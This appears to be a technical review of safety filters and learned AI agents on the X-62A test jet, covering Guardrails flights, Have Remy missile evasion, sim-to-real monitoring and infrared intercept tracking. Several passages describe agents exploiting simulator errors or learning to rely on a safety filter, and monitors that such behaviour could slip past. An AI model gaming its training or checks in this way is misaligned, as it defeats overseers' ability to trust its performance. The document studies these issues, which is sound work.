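The software also needs a prediction horizon, T, which is how far ahead it calculates the backup manoeuvre. If T were only 2 seconds in the original example, the prediction would end with the jet 520 feet above the floor but still descending at 180 feet per second, so it would not show whether the jet could stay above the floor. Guardrails addresses this by checking that the aircraft ends the prediction in a condition it can maintain safely, such as level flight above the floor. A second function, h_b, is zero or positive when the aircraft is in such a condition.

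The full measure combines the two checks:

h_I(x) = min { h_b(x_T), smallest value of h(x_t) for 0 ≤ t ≤ T }

Here x is the aircraft's current state, including its position, altitude and attitude, and x_t is its predicted state t seconds into the backup manoeuvre. The formula takes the worst moment of the predicted recovery, or the condition at the end if that is worse. In the example, h_I is 250 feet, assuming h_b is at least that large.

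The implicit safe set, S, contains every state from which the backup manoeuvre would work:

S = { x : h_I(x) ≥ 0 }

It is "implicit" because nobody has to map its boundary beforehand. The software checks the current state by predicting what would happen next.

### The connection with control barrier functions

Guardrails comes from the theory of control barrier functions. These are safety functions for which some command is always available to stop the margin from shrinking too fast. The condition is

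dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is zero when h is zero and increases with h. For example, if α(h) is half of h per second, a margin of 1,000 feet may shrink by up to 500 feet per second, but a margin of 100 feet may shrink by only 50. At zero it may not shrink at all, so the aircraft can reach the limit but not cross it.

The usual filter looks for the command that satisfies this condition and is closest to the requested one. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* used this method in simulation to keep an aircraft away from other traffic and inside a permitted area.

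Applying the method to a real jet is harder. Pulling more g changes the rate of descent gradually, not at once, so height above the floor does not qualify as a control barrier function and the designer needs a more complicated one. The simulated filter also had no built-in limits on how hard a manoeuvre it could command. Capping the commands would have been easy, but the mathematical guarantee would no longer have applied.

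Guardrails avoids both problems by predicting a recovery that uses only commands within the aircraft's limits. It uses only the value of h_I to decide how to mix the two commands, so it doesn't have to calculate how h_I would change with each part of the aircraft's state, which would take a lot of computing.

### Blending the commands

The command that Guardrails sends to the aircraft is

(1 − λ) × requested command + λ × backup command

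where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. At 0 the requested command passes unchanged, and at 1 the backup manoeuvre takes over completely. Singletary and colleagues set the weight with

λ = e^(−β · max{0, h_I})

where β determines how close to the limit the filter starts to have a noticeable effect.

Suppose an agent keeps requesting 1 g, which roughly maintains the descent in the example, while the backup manoeuvre calls for 2.9 g. With β at 0.01 per foot, a value chosen only for illustration, the commands are:

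| Margin after recovery (h_I) | Weight of backup (λ) | Command sent |
|---|---|---|
| 500 ft | 0.01 | 1.0 g |
| 250 ft | 0.08 | 1.2 g |
| 100 ft | 0.37 | 1.7 g |
| 50 ft | 0.61 | 2.2 g |
| 0 ft | 1.00 | 2.9 g |

A simple switch would have commanded 1 g until the margin reached zero and then jumped to 2.9 g. The filter starts pulling up earlier, which slows the descent. A full recovery would then need less height and the margin shrinks more slowly, so the jet may never reach the bottom row.

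The drawback is that the filter interferes before it has to. A larger β would reduce this but make the filter more abrupt. If β were five times as large, λ would not reach 0.08 until the margin was 50 feet, which the jet covers in a sixth of a second at 300 feet per second.

### The flights of September 2024

The five Guardrails flights took place between 9 and 20 September 2024. Singletary and colleagues believe the flights were the first use of control barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. The pilots tried to break limits on g, altitude and the area in which the jet could fly.

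The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn, in whichever direction was shorter, to take the jet away from a forbidden area. At 200 metres per second and 60 degrees of bank, the turn has a radius of about 2.4 kilometres and takes about 37 seconds. A jet flying straight at the boundary would therefore have to start turning at least 2.4 kilometres away.

For the altitude test, the team set a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet. The pilot started just below 21,000 feet and tried to climb through the ceiling, then descend through the floor. The jet stayed within both limits. The pilot always had some control because λ never reached 1, and λ fell quickly whenever the pilot turned away from a limit.

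Next, the pilot flew straight at a geofence, a virtual boundary around forbidden airspace. After about 25 seconds, Guardrails began to bank the jet and turned it to fly alongside the boundary. The pilot then spent about 25 seconds trying to roll towards the forbidden side. This time λ was close to 1, and the jet hardly rolled.

Later tests combined the limits. In one, the pilot descended towards both the geofence and the altitude floor, and Guardrails banked the jet to about 75 degrees. The pilot tried to roll into the forbidden area, flew away from it, then turned back hard and tried again with the nose down. When the jet reached the floor, the pilot pulled sharply on the stick. Guardrails let the jet climb but capped the command at 4 g.

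An aircraft banked at 75 degrees needs about 3.9 g to hold its altitude, so the 4 g limit left almost nothing for a climb until the bank decreased. In the longest test, the pilot repeatedly pushed against the limits for ten minutes.

The altitude and geofence limits held throughout. The load factor slightly overshot its limit, but Singletary and colleagues count all 14 test points as successes. Guardrails predicted a recovery to enforce the other two limits, but for load factor it only cut off commands below 0.2 g or above 4 g. A lower cap or a better model of the actuators could prevent the overshoot.

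### Where the guarantee could fail

The mathematical proof shows that the filter works on a model of the aircraft, so it applies to the real jet only as far as the model matches it. The model treats the jet as a point that always moves exactly where its nose is pointing, and it leaves out wind. Wind could matter over a long prediction. The jet needs about 18 seconds to turn through 90 degrees, and in that time a wind of 20 metres per second towards the geofence would carry the jet nearly 400 metres closer than predicted.

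Singletary and colleagues reply that similar filters based on very simple models have worked on drones, four-legged robots and hopping robots. The September flights support their argument, but errors in the model may matter more in faster manoeuvres or worse weather.

Loss of speed was another weakness. The guardrails controlled roll rate and load factor but not the throttle, and the jet slowed rapidly in some tests. A slower jet has less lift available for a recovery. The team suggests adding limits on pitch and on the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

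The filter also made the jet bounce gently up and down when the pilot kept pushing towards the altitude floor, because the pilot gradually regained control as the jet moved away from the floor and then pushed it back down. Giving the backup manoeuvre more weight would reduce the bouncing, but the team had chosen to leave the pilot as much control as possible. Guardrails started to act relatively far above the floor, which would be a handicap in a low-level fight.

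The backup turn assumes that the jet is upright, but a dogfighting aircraft may be upside down. The published geofence formula also describes a single straight boundary. Turning away from it is enough if the airspace behind the jet is open, but in an enclosed test range the jet would eventually reach another side. The 2021 tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues describes a possible solution: the aircraft ends its recovery by circling in a safe area.

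In these flights, Guardrails had no rule for avoiding other aircraft. Such a rule would be one of the most important limits to add for a dogfight or an intercept. The team proposes using the distance to the other aircraft as part of the safety function and an evasive turn as the backup manoeuvre.

The number of Guardrails tests is also small. The U.S. Air Force says Auto GCAS had completed 103 test flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure by autumn 2010. If each trial were an independent repeat under the same conditions, 1,670 successes would rule out a failure rate above about 0.2 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, while the 14 successes in the Guardrails tests would rule out only a rate above about 19 per cent. The comparison is rough because the Guardrails test points varied and some included several attempts to break a limit. Singletary also has an interest in the result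 because he runs 3Laws, a company that develops safety software for robots.

### A human made the requests

A human pilot made every request in these flights, so they did not show Guardrails supervising an AI agent. Singletary and colleagues present the software as suitable for both human pilots and AI agents. The proof gives this some support, because it applies whether the commands come from a person or a neural network, as long as they meet certain continuity conditions. A test pilot deliberately trying to break the limits also puts the software through a demanding test.

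An agent could still cause different problems. If it trained without the filter, the aircraft would no longer respond to its commands as expected once the filter was on. The agent might keep giving the same command and hold the jet against a limit, much as the pilot did at the altitude floor. Developers could include the filter in training, an option Hobbs and colleagues mention in their 2022 safety analysis. But the agent might then learn to dive at the floor and rely on the filter to pull up, unless the reward discouraged it.

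That analysis had proposed a more direct test, called Have Leash. A neural network would fly the X-62A or a Learjet into formation with a crewed aircraft, while a filter would prevent collisions and keep the jet inside a geofence. The jet's existing safety trips would be the first backup, and a safety pilot would be the last. The 2024 flights tested a filter on the real aircraft, but without the neural network or the second aircraft.

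*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* provides the closest evidence for an agent. A neural network flew a model of the X-62A under a related filter, but only in simulation. The school tested further safety rules in HAVE HOLIDAYS in April 2026, when a third-party agent was also on the jet. Kohler does not report how the rules worked or whether they ever corrected the agent.

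## 2025: agents trained to evade simulated missiles

Lockheed Martin wrote much of the software that lets an agent fly the X-62A, but until late 2025 other developers had built every learned agent that flew the jet. Lockheed's own agents first flew it in Have Remy, a project with the Test Pilot School in which the agents tried to evade simulated missiles. The company's engineers had started the year before with slower aircraft and an easier form of control.

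### Trials over Iowa

According to Inside Defense, a Lockheed Martin agent flew one of the University of Iowa Operator Performance Laboratory's L-29 Delfin jet trainers on two flights on 22 May 2024, with eight test cases on each. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Demonstrates AI for Air-to-Air Tactical Intercepts* (2024) describes cases ranging from head-on fights to ones in which the agent had to defeat an incoming missile.

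The opponent existed only in software, so all the agent's data about it was synthetic. The L-29's motion was real, but the agent commanded only heading, speed and altitude. If it commanded a heading of due west, other software worked out the bank angle and kept correcting until the jet pointed west. If a real L-29 rolled more slowly than the simulated one, those corrections would compensate for most of the difference.

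Lockheed Martin reported "clean sim-to-real transfer". Tom Schnell, a professor at the laboratory, said the complete system "performed even better in live flight than in simulation". Neither gave figures, and Schnell's remark is less reassuring than it sounds. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, define the performance gap as

|J_sim − J_real|

where J is the total reward an agent can expect to collect, with later rewards counting for less. The bars mean that only the size of the difference matters. A surprisingly good flight also shows that the simulation predicted the wrong result, and the next error may go the other way.

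Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Demonstrates Airborne Battle Management of AI-Controlled Aircraft* (November 2024) describes the later trial, which used three aircraft. A human "battle manager" in an L-39 jet used a touchscreen to assign targets to two AI-controlled L-29s, which then worked together against two mock enemy jets. The company did not specify whether the enemy jets were real aircraft, but it said that it simulated the weapons and the mission systems, a term that normally includes sensors.

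The L-29s stood in for drones. According to The War Zone, US rules tightly restrict uncrewed flight, so developers often use jets that can carry a pilot.

### Seconds to get out of the way

Have Remy was a test management project, the type that ends the Test Pilot School's 49-week course. Students worked on it with Skunk Works throughout 2025. The pilots named it after the rat in the film *Ratatouille*, who controls a cook's movements.

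The students first defined the scenario, in which a missile attacks the jet and the agent has to evade it. Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* describes the threat as a surface-to-air missile.

A jet can sometimes escape a missile that is much faster and can pull far more g, because speed makes a turn wider. The radius of a level turn is

V² / (g√(n² − 1))

where V is speed and n is the load factor. A fighter at 250 metres per second and 6 g turns in a radius of about 1.1 kilometres. A missile at 1,000 metres per second needs about 2.5 kilometres even at 40 g. If the jet turns hard at the right moment, the missile may be unable to follow. If it turns too early, the missile has time to correct its course. At that speed, a missile covers 10 kilometres in ten seconds, so the agent's timing matters a great deal.

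Pilots also use chaff, flares and jamming against missiles, as The Aviationist noted when Lockheed Martin announced the project. The public descriptions of Have Remy cover only manoeuvring.

### From dozens of agents to five

The fullest account comes from Aerospace America, which interviewed three participants: flight test engineer James Wang, fighter pilot Young Wu, and Lockheed Martin manager Matthew Beard.

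Lockheed Martin first developed "dozens of different agents", Wu said, and engineers tested them against simplified, randomised missile attacks. The best performers moved to a medium-fidelity simulation and then a high-fidelity one. At the last stage, students sat in a simulator cockpit and watched the agents fly the manoeuvres planned for the real jet. The team chose at least five agents for about six flights over Edwards in autumn 2025.

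A simple simulation runs quickly, so engineers can use it to train and compare many agents. But an agent can score well by exploiting the simulator's errors, as Aljalbout and colleagues describe. Choosing the top scorers could favour the agents that had found the most errors. A more detailed simulator has fewer errors, and an agent that depends on a flaw in the simple one should do worse there. Flying several agents also meant that the result did not depend on a single choice made in simulation.

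Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports more than 100 test points. That is about 17 per flight, compared with just over three intercepts per flight in HAVE HEAT. A simulated missile makes this pace easier because the crew can start another attack without waiting for a second aircraft to get back into position. But if the team divided the test points evenly among five agents, each flew only about 20.

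### Training on many versions of the jet

The simple simulations used domain randomisation, the training on varied physics and scenarios that Lockheed Martin's team had recommended after AlphaDogfight. In the formula in *Domain Randomization for Robust, Affordable and Effective Closed-loop Control of Soft Robots* (2023), the agent learns the policy that maximises

E_ξ [ E ( Σ γᵗ rₜ ) ]

Here ξ is a set of physical properties that the simulator draws at random at the start of each attempt. The inner part is the reward the agent can expect with those properties, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is the discount on later rewards. The outer E averages over all possible draws, so an agent that does well with one set of properties and badly with the rest will score poorly.

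Suppose the agent is flying level at 1 g and commands 5.9 g. The simple model from the Guardrails flights has a constant, τ, that sets how quickly the jet responds. After half a second, the jet would reach 5.5 g if τ were 0.2 seconds, 4.5 g if it were 0.4 and only 3.3 g if it were 0.8. An agent that had trained only on the quickest version would start its turn too late in the slowest one. Training on all three would push it towards timing that works reasonably well in each. (These values are only for illustration, as Lockheed Martin has not published what it varied.)

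However, a compromise may not be the best timing for any particular jet. An agent with memory can do better because it can observe how the aircraft responded to its first commands and adjust the next ones. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) found in robot experiments that policies with memory handled more variation and transferred better to real machines.

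The method assumes that the real aircraft falls within the range of simulated ones. Wang hoped that "the real-world dynamics are some intersection of all the domain randomizations". *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real* (2021) formally states the same condition, that the random draw must have some chance of producing the properties of the real world.

Widening the range does not always satisfy that condition. According to *World Models* (2026), domain randomisation changes the numbers in a physics model but not its structure. The X-62A's small overshoot in the Guardrails flights is an example. Engineers could randomise τ for a billion attempts, and the agent would never meet an overshoot unless they first added the missing actuator delay to the model.

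### Billions of simulated missions

Lockheed Martin trained the agents with a simulation engine named Supermassive. Autonomy Global's *Burning Down the Miracles*, which reports a briefing by Skunk Works head OJ Sanchez, explains that the company moved training from ordinary processors to graphics processors. These chips do many similar calculations at once, so they can simulate large numbers of aircraft together. This let the company run billions of simulated engagements overnight, which would once have taken years.

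Finishing even one billion engagements in a 12-hour night would require completing about 23,000 every second. At 20 seconds each, they would add up to more than 600 years of flying. Lockheed Martin had taken up to a month to train its low-level policies for AlphaDogfight, although dogfighting was a different and probably harder task.

Engineers who can retrain an agent overnight can try a new reward or correct a mistake the next day. Fast training also lets them cover many combinations of missile speed, direction and aircraft response.

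The number of missions is much weaker evidence of how good the agents were. Lockheed Martin has not said how many different situations the missions covered, how the missions were divided among the dozens of agents, or how often the agents survived. The number is also not evidence that the simulator was accurate, since anything important about the jet that the simulator left out would have been missing from every mission.

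### One run in the air

Before a flight, the students loaded agents onto a tablet and connected it to the X-62A. The two crew members flew the takeoff manually. Once airborne, they selected a scenario and an agent and "hit 'go' on the tablet", as Wu put it.

The agent then took control and responded to a missile simulated in a live, virtual and constructive environment, the military's term for a system that connects real aircraft with people in simulators and with computer-generated forces. The run ended when the jet dodged the missile, the missile hit the jet or the agent exceeded a safety limit. The crew then took back control and either landed or set up another run, perhaps with a different agent.

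Autonomy Global reports that the agents pulled just under 6 g, "right at the aircraft's limit". An F-16 can normally pull about 9 g, so this limit was presumably specific to the X-62A or to these tests. At 250 metres per second, a level turn at 6 g changes the jet's heading by about 13 degrees per second, compared with 20 at 9 g.

The agents also had to stay above a minimum speed. Turning hard slows a jet, and the maximum lift its wings can produce is proportional to the square of its speed. A jet that can just reach 6 g at one speed can reach only 1.5 g at half that speed, which would leave it almost unable to dodge.

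According to Autonomy Global, none of the test points required the pilot to intervene. But exceeding a safety limit could end a run, and the participants did not say whether this happened.

### The turn that went the wrong way

Most of the manoeuvres were familiar to the pilots, such as rolling upside down and pulling, or weaving from side to side. But on one run, the agent needed to turn left while Wang was in the front seat. A pilot would normally bank left and pull back on the stick, whereas the agent banked right and pushed it forward. This lifted the crew out of their seats as the jet curved left and dived. Wang described the flight as "extremely nauseating".

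Pushing hard enough makes the load factor negative, so the wings push the jet towards its belly. With the jet banked 60 degrees to the right and the load factor at −1, that force points left and down. It accelerates the jet to the left at 0.87 g and downward at 0.5 g. Gravity adds another 1 g downward, so the jet turns left while accelerating downward at 1.5 g, faster than in free fall.

A pilot could produce the same force by rolling 120 degrees to the left and pulling 1 g, but the agent's method takes half as much roll. Pilots strongly prefer the longer roll because negative g throws them against their straps and forces blood towards the head. An agent has no such preference unless its designers put one into the reward. This may explain the turn, though Wang gave no bank angle and Lockheed Martin has not published the reward.

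The 2024 guardrail settings, which cut off any command below 0.2 g, would have prevented this manoeuvre. That would have been easier on the crew, but a drone has no crew to protect, and pushing the nose down might sometimes be the quickest way to evade a missile.

We also can't tell from the surprise whether the agent transferred badly, because Wang did not say whether it had made the same turn in the simulator. If it had, the transfer was good, however odd the turn felt, but if it had banked left in the simulator, something had gone wrong between the simulator and the jet.

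### Flying, fixing and flying again

After a flight, Lockheed Martin's engineers recreated the agent's behaviour in simulation, a step they call real-to-sim transfer. This let them find the cause of a problem without another flight, change the software, test it and send an update to the jet within hours. The Aviationist could not tell from the company's announcement whether the flights formed a repeated cycle or a single pass. Autonomy Global reported that the team updated the software almost overnight after each batch of flights and flew again the next day, which suggests a repeated cycle.

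*Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes another project, in which researchers had trouble when they first put their controller on a small aircraft. They could not tell whether the controller or its perception of the target was at fault. They then replaced the target with a virtual one, and the aircraft intercepted it, which showed that the controller worked. In earlier flights, the aircraft's data had also arrived 10 to 20 times a second, whereas the controller had trained on data arriving 40 to 50 times a second.

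Because the missile in Have Remy was simulated, sensor errors could not be the cause of a bad manoeuvre, much as the data link had ruled them out in the 2023 dogfights.

Flight data can also improve training. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) examines a method that uses recordings from the real system to concentrate the simulator's random variations on plausible physics, so the agent spends less time training on unrealistic aircraft. Lockheed Martin has not said whether it used this method.

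Frequent updates make the results harder to interpret, as they did in Air Combat Evolution. The 100 test points were spread across successive versions of an agent still in development. And after engineers adjust a simulation to match one flight, that match is weak evidence that the simulation will predict another flight.

### Checking flight against simulation

The students also gave feedback on new monitoring algorithms, which Lockheed Martin says assess how closely an AI agent's flying in the jet matches its flying in the simulator.

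Suppose an agent in simulation responds to a particular missile by rolling 120 degrees and reaching 5.8 g within two seconds. If in flight it rolls only 90 degrees and reaches only 4 g, the simulation's model of the aircraft may be wrong, or the agent's data may be arriving late. Finding the discrepancy can be useful even if the jet escapes, because the same fault might matter more on the next run.

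Some difference between the simulated and real flights is normal, because a slightly different starting speed or a gust of wind can change the whole manoeuvre. One solution would be to simulate the run many times with small variations and raise an alarm only if the real flight fell outside the range of simulated results. Lockheed Martin has not published its method, how large a difference it allowed, or whether the algorithms ever found a problem.

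A monitor of this kind checks whether the agent flies as it did in simulation, so it would approve a bad manoeuvre if the agent had made the same one there.

### Whether the agent detected a missile

Some reports give the impression that the agent detected the missile on its own. Defense One wrote that "the onboard AI detected the missile", and Autonomy Global wrote that the team was testing whether the agent could detect a threat. According to Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force's X-62A Aircraft Hosts Lockheed Martin's Tactical AI*, the software "sensed the threat cue".

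The agent received data about the missile from software and reacted to it. No missile was in the air for a sensor to detect, so the agent "detected" one only in the sense that it registered this data. Wu, who took part, said the agent responded to a simulated missile. Defense One also mentions a simulated warning and quotes Sanchez as saying that a "missile signal or warning came in".

The participants did not say what the data contained. It may have been the missile's exact position and speed, or something closer to a real warning, which may come late, be false, or give a direction without a distance. An agent with exact data can time its turn much more precisely.

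### A test of transfer, not survival

Wang, Wu and Beard wanted to know whether an agent trained with their method would behave in the jet as it had in simulation, and all three said that it did. They all stressed that the aim was not to dodge every missile, and in some scenarios escape was impossible.

Nobody has published a survival rate for Have Remy. *Learning-Based Multi-Stage Strategy for a Fixed-Wing Aircraft to Evade a Missile* (2025) reports that a simulated F-16 escaped about 81 per cent of the time, and 85 per cent when it detected the missile more than 8 kilometres away. Those figures come from simulation alone, so they don't measure how well the agent's performance transfers to real flight. To measure transfer, the Have Remy team would need to publish survival rates for the same scenarios in flight and in the simulator.

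Lockheed Martin calls the transfer from simulation to flight "robust", but no figure for it is public, such as the difference between simulated and flown paths or the number of test points on which the two agreed. The public evidence is therefore the judgement of people who worked on the project. The pilots among them could recognise a manoeuvre they had watched in the simulator, but readers cannot tell how close the match was.

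The flights also tested only part of what would have to carry over from training to combat. The jet was real, so errors in the simulated aircraft could show up in the air. But the missile was simulated in both training and flight. If both simulations were unrealistic in the same way, the agent could have learned to exploit the flaw and still succeeded over Edwards.

Wang and Wu expect other programmes, including DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, to use the project's methods for training and evaluating agents. Lockheed Martin used Supermassive again to create the agents for the April 2026 intercepts, in which a sensor on the X-62A had to track a real aircraft.

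## What an infrared sensor tells an interceptor

Before April 2026, every agent that flew the X-62A received its opponent's position as ready-made data. An infrared search and track system (IRST) finds an aircraft by its heat and measures the direction to it, but not the distance.

Research on learned interception often leaves out how an interceptor would detect its target and estimate the target's motion. For example, Gavin, Lacroix and Bronz (2026), in *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, trained one small drone to catch another in a net, but gave it the target's relative position and velocity directly.

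### Two angles and a warm spot

An aircraft stands out in infrared because its engine exhaust and its skin, which the passing air heats, are warmer than the sky behind it. The sensor measures the horizontal and vertical angles to the target and how bright the target appears.

Brightness is a poor guide to distance. A dim spot may be a fighter far away or a cooler aircraft nearby, and the same jet looks brighter from behind, where its exhaust is visible. According to published figures, the Eurofighter Typhoon's sensor can detect a subsonic fighter at about 50 kilometres from the front and 90 from the rear.

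Apparent size is no more useful at long range. A T-38's wings span about 7.7 metres, so at 20 kilometres the jet looks as wide as a 1-millimetre object 2.6 metres away, and an infrared sensor may register it as a single point.

Fighters carry an infrared search and track (IRST) sensor anyway because it emits no signal that can warn the target. A radar has to emit one, since it measures distance by timing the echo. The TWZ article *Legion Infrared Search And Track Pods Can Now Carry Their Own Datalinks* adds that electronic jamming does not affect an IRST, and that an aircraft designed to avoid radar still gives off heat.

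### From a spot to a track

The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, lists the main parts of a US Navy IRST as an infrared receiver, a processor, an inertial measurement unit and a cooling and heating system. The inertial unit measures how the sensor is turning. The processor uses this measurement to convert a spot's position in the image into a direction in the outside world. Without it, every roll of the jet would look like target movement.

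A warm spot in a single image could be an aircraft, the sunlit edge of a cloud or electronic noise. The software therefore looks for spots in successive images that a single moving object could have produced, and joins them into a track. Electronic noise is random and seldom forms a steady path. The edge of a cloud is harder to reject because it can appear in many successive images and drift slowly, much as a distant aircraft does.

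A tracking filter then smooths the measurements and fills the gaps between them. The best-known kind, the Kalman filter, predicts where the target should appear next and corrects the prediction when a measurement arrives:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

In the simplest case, K is P / (P + R), where P is the variance (the square of the typical error) of the prediction and R is the variance of the measurement. If the prediction is typically off by 0.1 degrees and the measurement by 0.2 degrees, K is 0.2, and the filter moves its estimate a fifth of the way towards the measurement.

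If the target now flies behind a cloud, which blocks its infrared radiation, the filter can continue on predictions alone (called coasting), but its uncertainty grows. If the typical error of the prediction reaches 0.4 degrees, K rises to 0.8, so the new estimate moves 80% of the way from the prediction to the next detection. This is correct if the detection is the target, but if it is the edge of the cloud, the track jumps to the cloud. The target may also have turned while it was hidden, in which case the filter searches for it in the wrong place.

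Thinner cloud and haze shorten the sensor's range, and warm ground behind a low-flying target reduces the contrast, so good performance in easy conditions may not hold in harder ones. DOT&E reported for fiscal 2016 that the Navy's Block I IRST could not track reliably enough to support weapons in realistic fighter conditions. The contract specification covered only a narrow part of those conditions, so meeting it did not ensure the system would be useful in combat. Block I used older technology derived from the F-14's sensor, so the finding does not directly apply to the pod on the X-62A.

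### The Legion Pod

The X-62A carried a Legion Pod, a cylinder that hangs under the aircraft and holds Lockheed Martin's IRST21 sensor. A Lockheed Martin fact sheet (2020) lists the pod as 16 inches in diameter, 98.5 inches long and less than 490 pounds. The company's product card from the same year gives the same dimensions but a maximum weight of 550 pounds.

The pod first flew in an operational test on an F-15 in September 2016 and on an F-16 in July 2020. That same month, an F-15 carrying it fired an AIM-9X, a short-range heat-seeking missile. The pod has its own processor and connects through a common interface, which Lockheed Martin says lets an aircraft carry it without changes to the aircraft's main flight software. That is convenient for a test jet whose equipment changes often.

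The Navy's newer Block II pod uses the same base sensor. TWZ's *New Details On F/A-18 Super Hornet’s Troubled IRST Pod* reports that the pod detected targets at useful ranges and produced stable tracks in tests. But it averaged only 14 hours between failures serious enough to affect a mission, while the Navy required 40. Some of the trouble came from software that falsely reported overheating. TWZ says that the two services' pods differ substantially and that it did not know how reliable the Air Force's was.

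### Flying to where the target will be

Suppose a target 20 kilometres away is crossing at right angles to the interceptor's line of sight at 200 metres per second. The interceptor flies at 250 metres per second. If it keeps its nose on the target, it will fly a long curve and reach the target from directly behind after about 222 seconds.

It can get there sooner by aiming ahead. To stay level with the target's sideways movement, the interceptor needs a sideways speed of 200 metres per second as well. The angle L between its course and the line of sight must therefore satisfy

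250 × sin L = 200

which gives L = arcsin(0.8), or about 53 degrees. The rest of the interceptor's speed, 250 × cos L, closes the distance at 150 metres per second. The two aircraft meet after 20,000 / 150, or about 133 seconds, almost a minute and a half sooner than in the chase.

On this course, the bearing to the target stays constant while the distance shrinks. Sailors use the same fact as a warning that two ships are about to collide.

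An interceptor can find the course without knowing the range or the target's speed. Proportional navigation, a guidance rule long used in missiles, turns the interceptor at a multiple of the rate at which the line of sight is rotating. In one form, the sideways acceleration is

a = N × V × Ω

where V is the interceptor's speed, Ω is the rotation rate of the line of sight in radians per second, and N is a fixed number, often about 3. If the interceptor in the example starts by pointing straight at the target, the line of sight rotates at 200 / 20,000, or 0.01 radians per second. With N at 3, the rule commands 7.5 metres per second squared, about three-quarters of a g. As the nose moves ahead of the target, the rotation slows and the command fades towards zero.

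A sensor that measures only angles is enough to guide an interceptor into a collision, but it is much less suitable for an intercept that has to end at a chosen position near another crewed aircraft, as those in April did. When the interceptor should slow down or turn in behind the target depends on the distance between them, and so does whether a missile could reach the target.

### Why a good intercept course hides the range

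A target at 10 kilometres with the same speed and direction would also stay at a constant bearing on the 53-degree course. The aircraft would meet after 67 seconds instead of 133, but the sensor would measure the same angles until then. The most direct course to the target therefore removes the change in angle that could reveal its distance.

For a stationary target, the remedy is easy. If the interceptor moves 500 metres sideways, the bearing shifts by 1.4 degrees when the target is 20 kilometres away and by 2.9 degrees when it is 10 kilometres away. For small angles, the range is

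R = b / θ

where b is the sideways distance and θ is the shift in radians. An error of δ in the shift changes the calculated range by about R²δ / b. With an error of 1 milliradian (0.057 degrees), that is 800 metres at 20 kilometres and 200 metres at 10. The same error in direction would misplace a target at 20 kilometres by only 20 metres to the side, so the sensor is far better at direction than at distance.

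A moving target spoils the calculation because its own movement shifts the bearing too. Let r be the target's starting position relative to the interceptor and v its relative velocity. If neither aircraft turns or changes speed, its relative position after time t is

r + vt

A second target that starts twice as far away in the same direction, with twice the relative velocity, would be at 2r + 2vt. It would always be in the same direction as the first target, so no number of bearings, however accurate, could distinguish the two.

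If the interceptor turns, it moves by an extra amount d, which its own navigation system can measure. The two relative positions become

r + vt − d  and  2r + 2vt − d

Since d does not double for the second target, the two targets now lie in different directions. If the turn puts the interceptor 500 metres to one side of where it would otherwise have been, the bearing shifts by 1.4 degrees for a target at 20 kilometres or 2.9 degrees for one at 10 kilometres, the same as for the stationary target.

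Zhang, Ning and Zhao (2026), in *Observability-Enhanced Target Motion Estimation via Bearing-Box*, give the general conditions for locating a target from bearings alone. The observer's motion must change in a way the target's does not, so against a target at constant velocity, the observer must change its velocity. Part of that change must be sideways to the line of sight, because speeding up straight towards the target leaves the bearing unchanged. If the target is also turning, a simple turn by the interceptor may not be enough. *Analysis of performance criteria for optimization based bearing only target tracking algorithms* (2020) adds that a target is easier to locate when its bearing changes quickly. On an intercept course, the bearing changes slowly.

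The interceptor therefore has to choose between flying the shortest course and leaving it for a while to learn the target's range. A learned agent could in principle discover a useful weave by itself if its reward depended on reaching the right position and its simulated sensor, like the real one, did not measure range.

A tracking filter can combine the bearings from before and after a turn. A particle filter, for example, keeps thousands of possible targets, all on the measured bearing but at different distances and speeds. While the interceptor flies straight, candidates at 5, 20 and 40 kilometres may all fit the measurements. After the turn, most of them no longer match the measured bearing, and the filter discards them. Zhang and colleagues note that particle filters need much more computing than Kalman filters, but that the standard extended Kalman filter is often unstable when it has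 only bearings.

With a second sensor, an aircraft can find a target's range without manoeuvring. Lockheed Martin's *New IRST Datalink Further Connects Pilots Across the Battlespace* (2021) explains that infrared search and track (IRST) sensors had relied on other onboard systems or on pilots' actions for range. In May 2021, the company connected Legion Pods on two F-15Cs by data link at an exercise in Alaska, and compared the result to the depth perception that two eyes give.

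Two aircraft triangulating a target can be much farther apart than a single interceptor can move in a few seconds. If they are 5 kilometres apart across the line of sight, a 1-milliradian error in the angle between their bearings changes the estimated range at 20 kilometres by only 80 metres. They measure at the same moment, so the target's movement hardly matters. The method works badly if one aircraft is directly behind the other, and each spot in one pod's image must be matched to the spot for the same aircraft in the other's.

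### A small aircraft with a real target

The Dutch study *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* is a rare detailed account of a learned interceptor that had to find its target with a sensor. The interceptor was a propeller-driven model aircraft weighing 2.87 kilograms, with an ordinary camera in its nose. The researchers used virtual targets after early flights in which they could not tell perception faults from control faults.

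Detection software on the aircraft draws a box around anything it recognises as a drone. The range comes from the width of the box, on the assumption that the target has a wingspan of 1.7 metres:

range = f × 1.7 / w

Here w is the width of the box in pixels, and f is a value that depends on the camera, about 1,108 pixels. A target 50 metres away is about 38 pixels wide. The researchers assumed that the error in w grows with distance. By their formula, the typical range error is about 4 metres at 50 metres and 21 metres at 100 metres. The sideways error at 100 metres is only 0.7 metres. A target with half the assumed wingspan would appear twice as far away as it was.

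A Kalman filter uses the boxes to estimate the target's position, velocity and acceleration, and keeps predicting them when detections stop. The neural network receives these estimates, the filter's uncertainty and the aircraft's own motion, and commands the throttle and control surfaces. The researchers first trained the network on the boxes alone, but it did not learn to intercept reliably. The final training reward included points for getting closer and for keeping the target near the centre of the image, and a penalty for losing it.

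In simulation, the network caught a manoeuvring target 78 per cent of the time, against 54 per cent for proportional navigation and 62 per cent for a controller that pointed straight at the target. The network succeeded in 83 per cent of tail chases, 58 per cent of head-on approaches and 47 per cent of approaches at 45 degrees.

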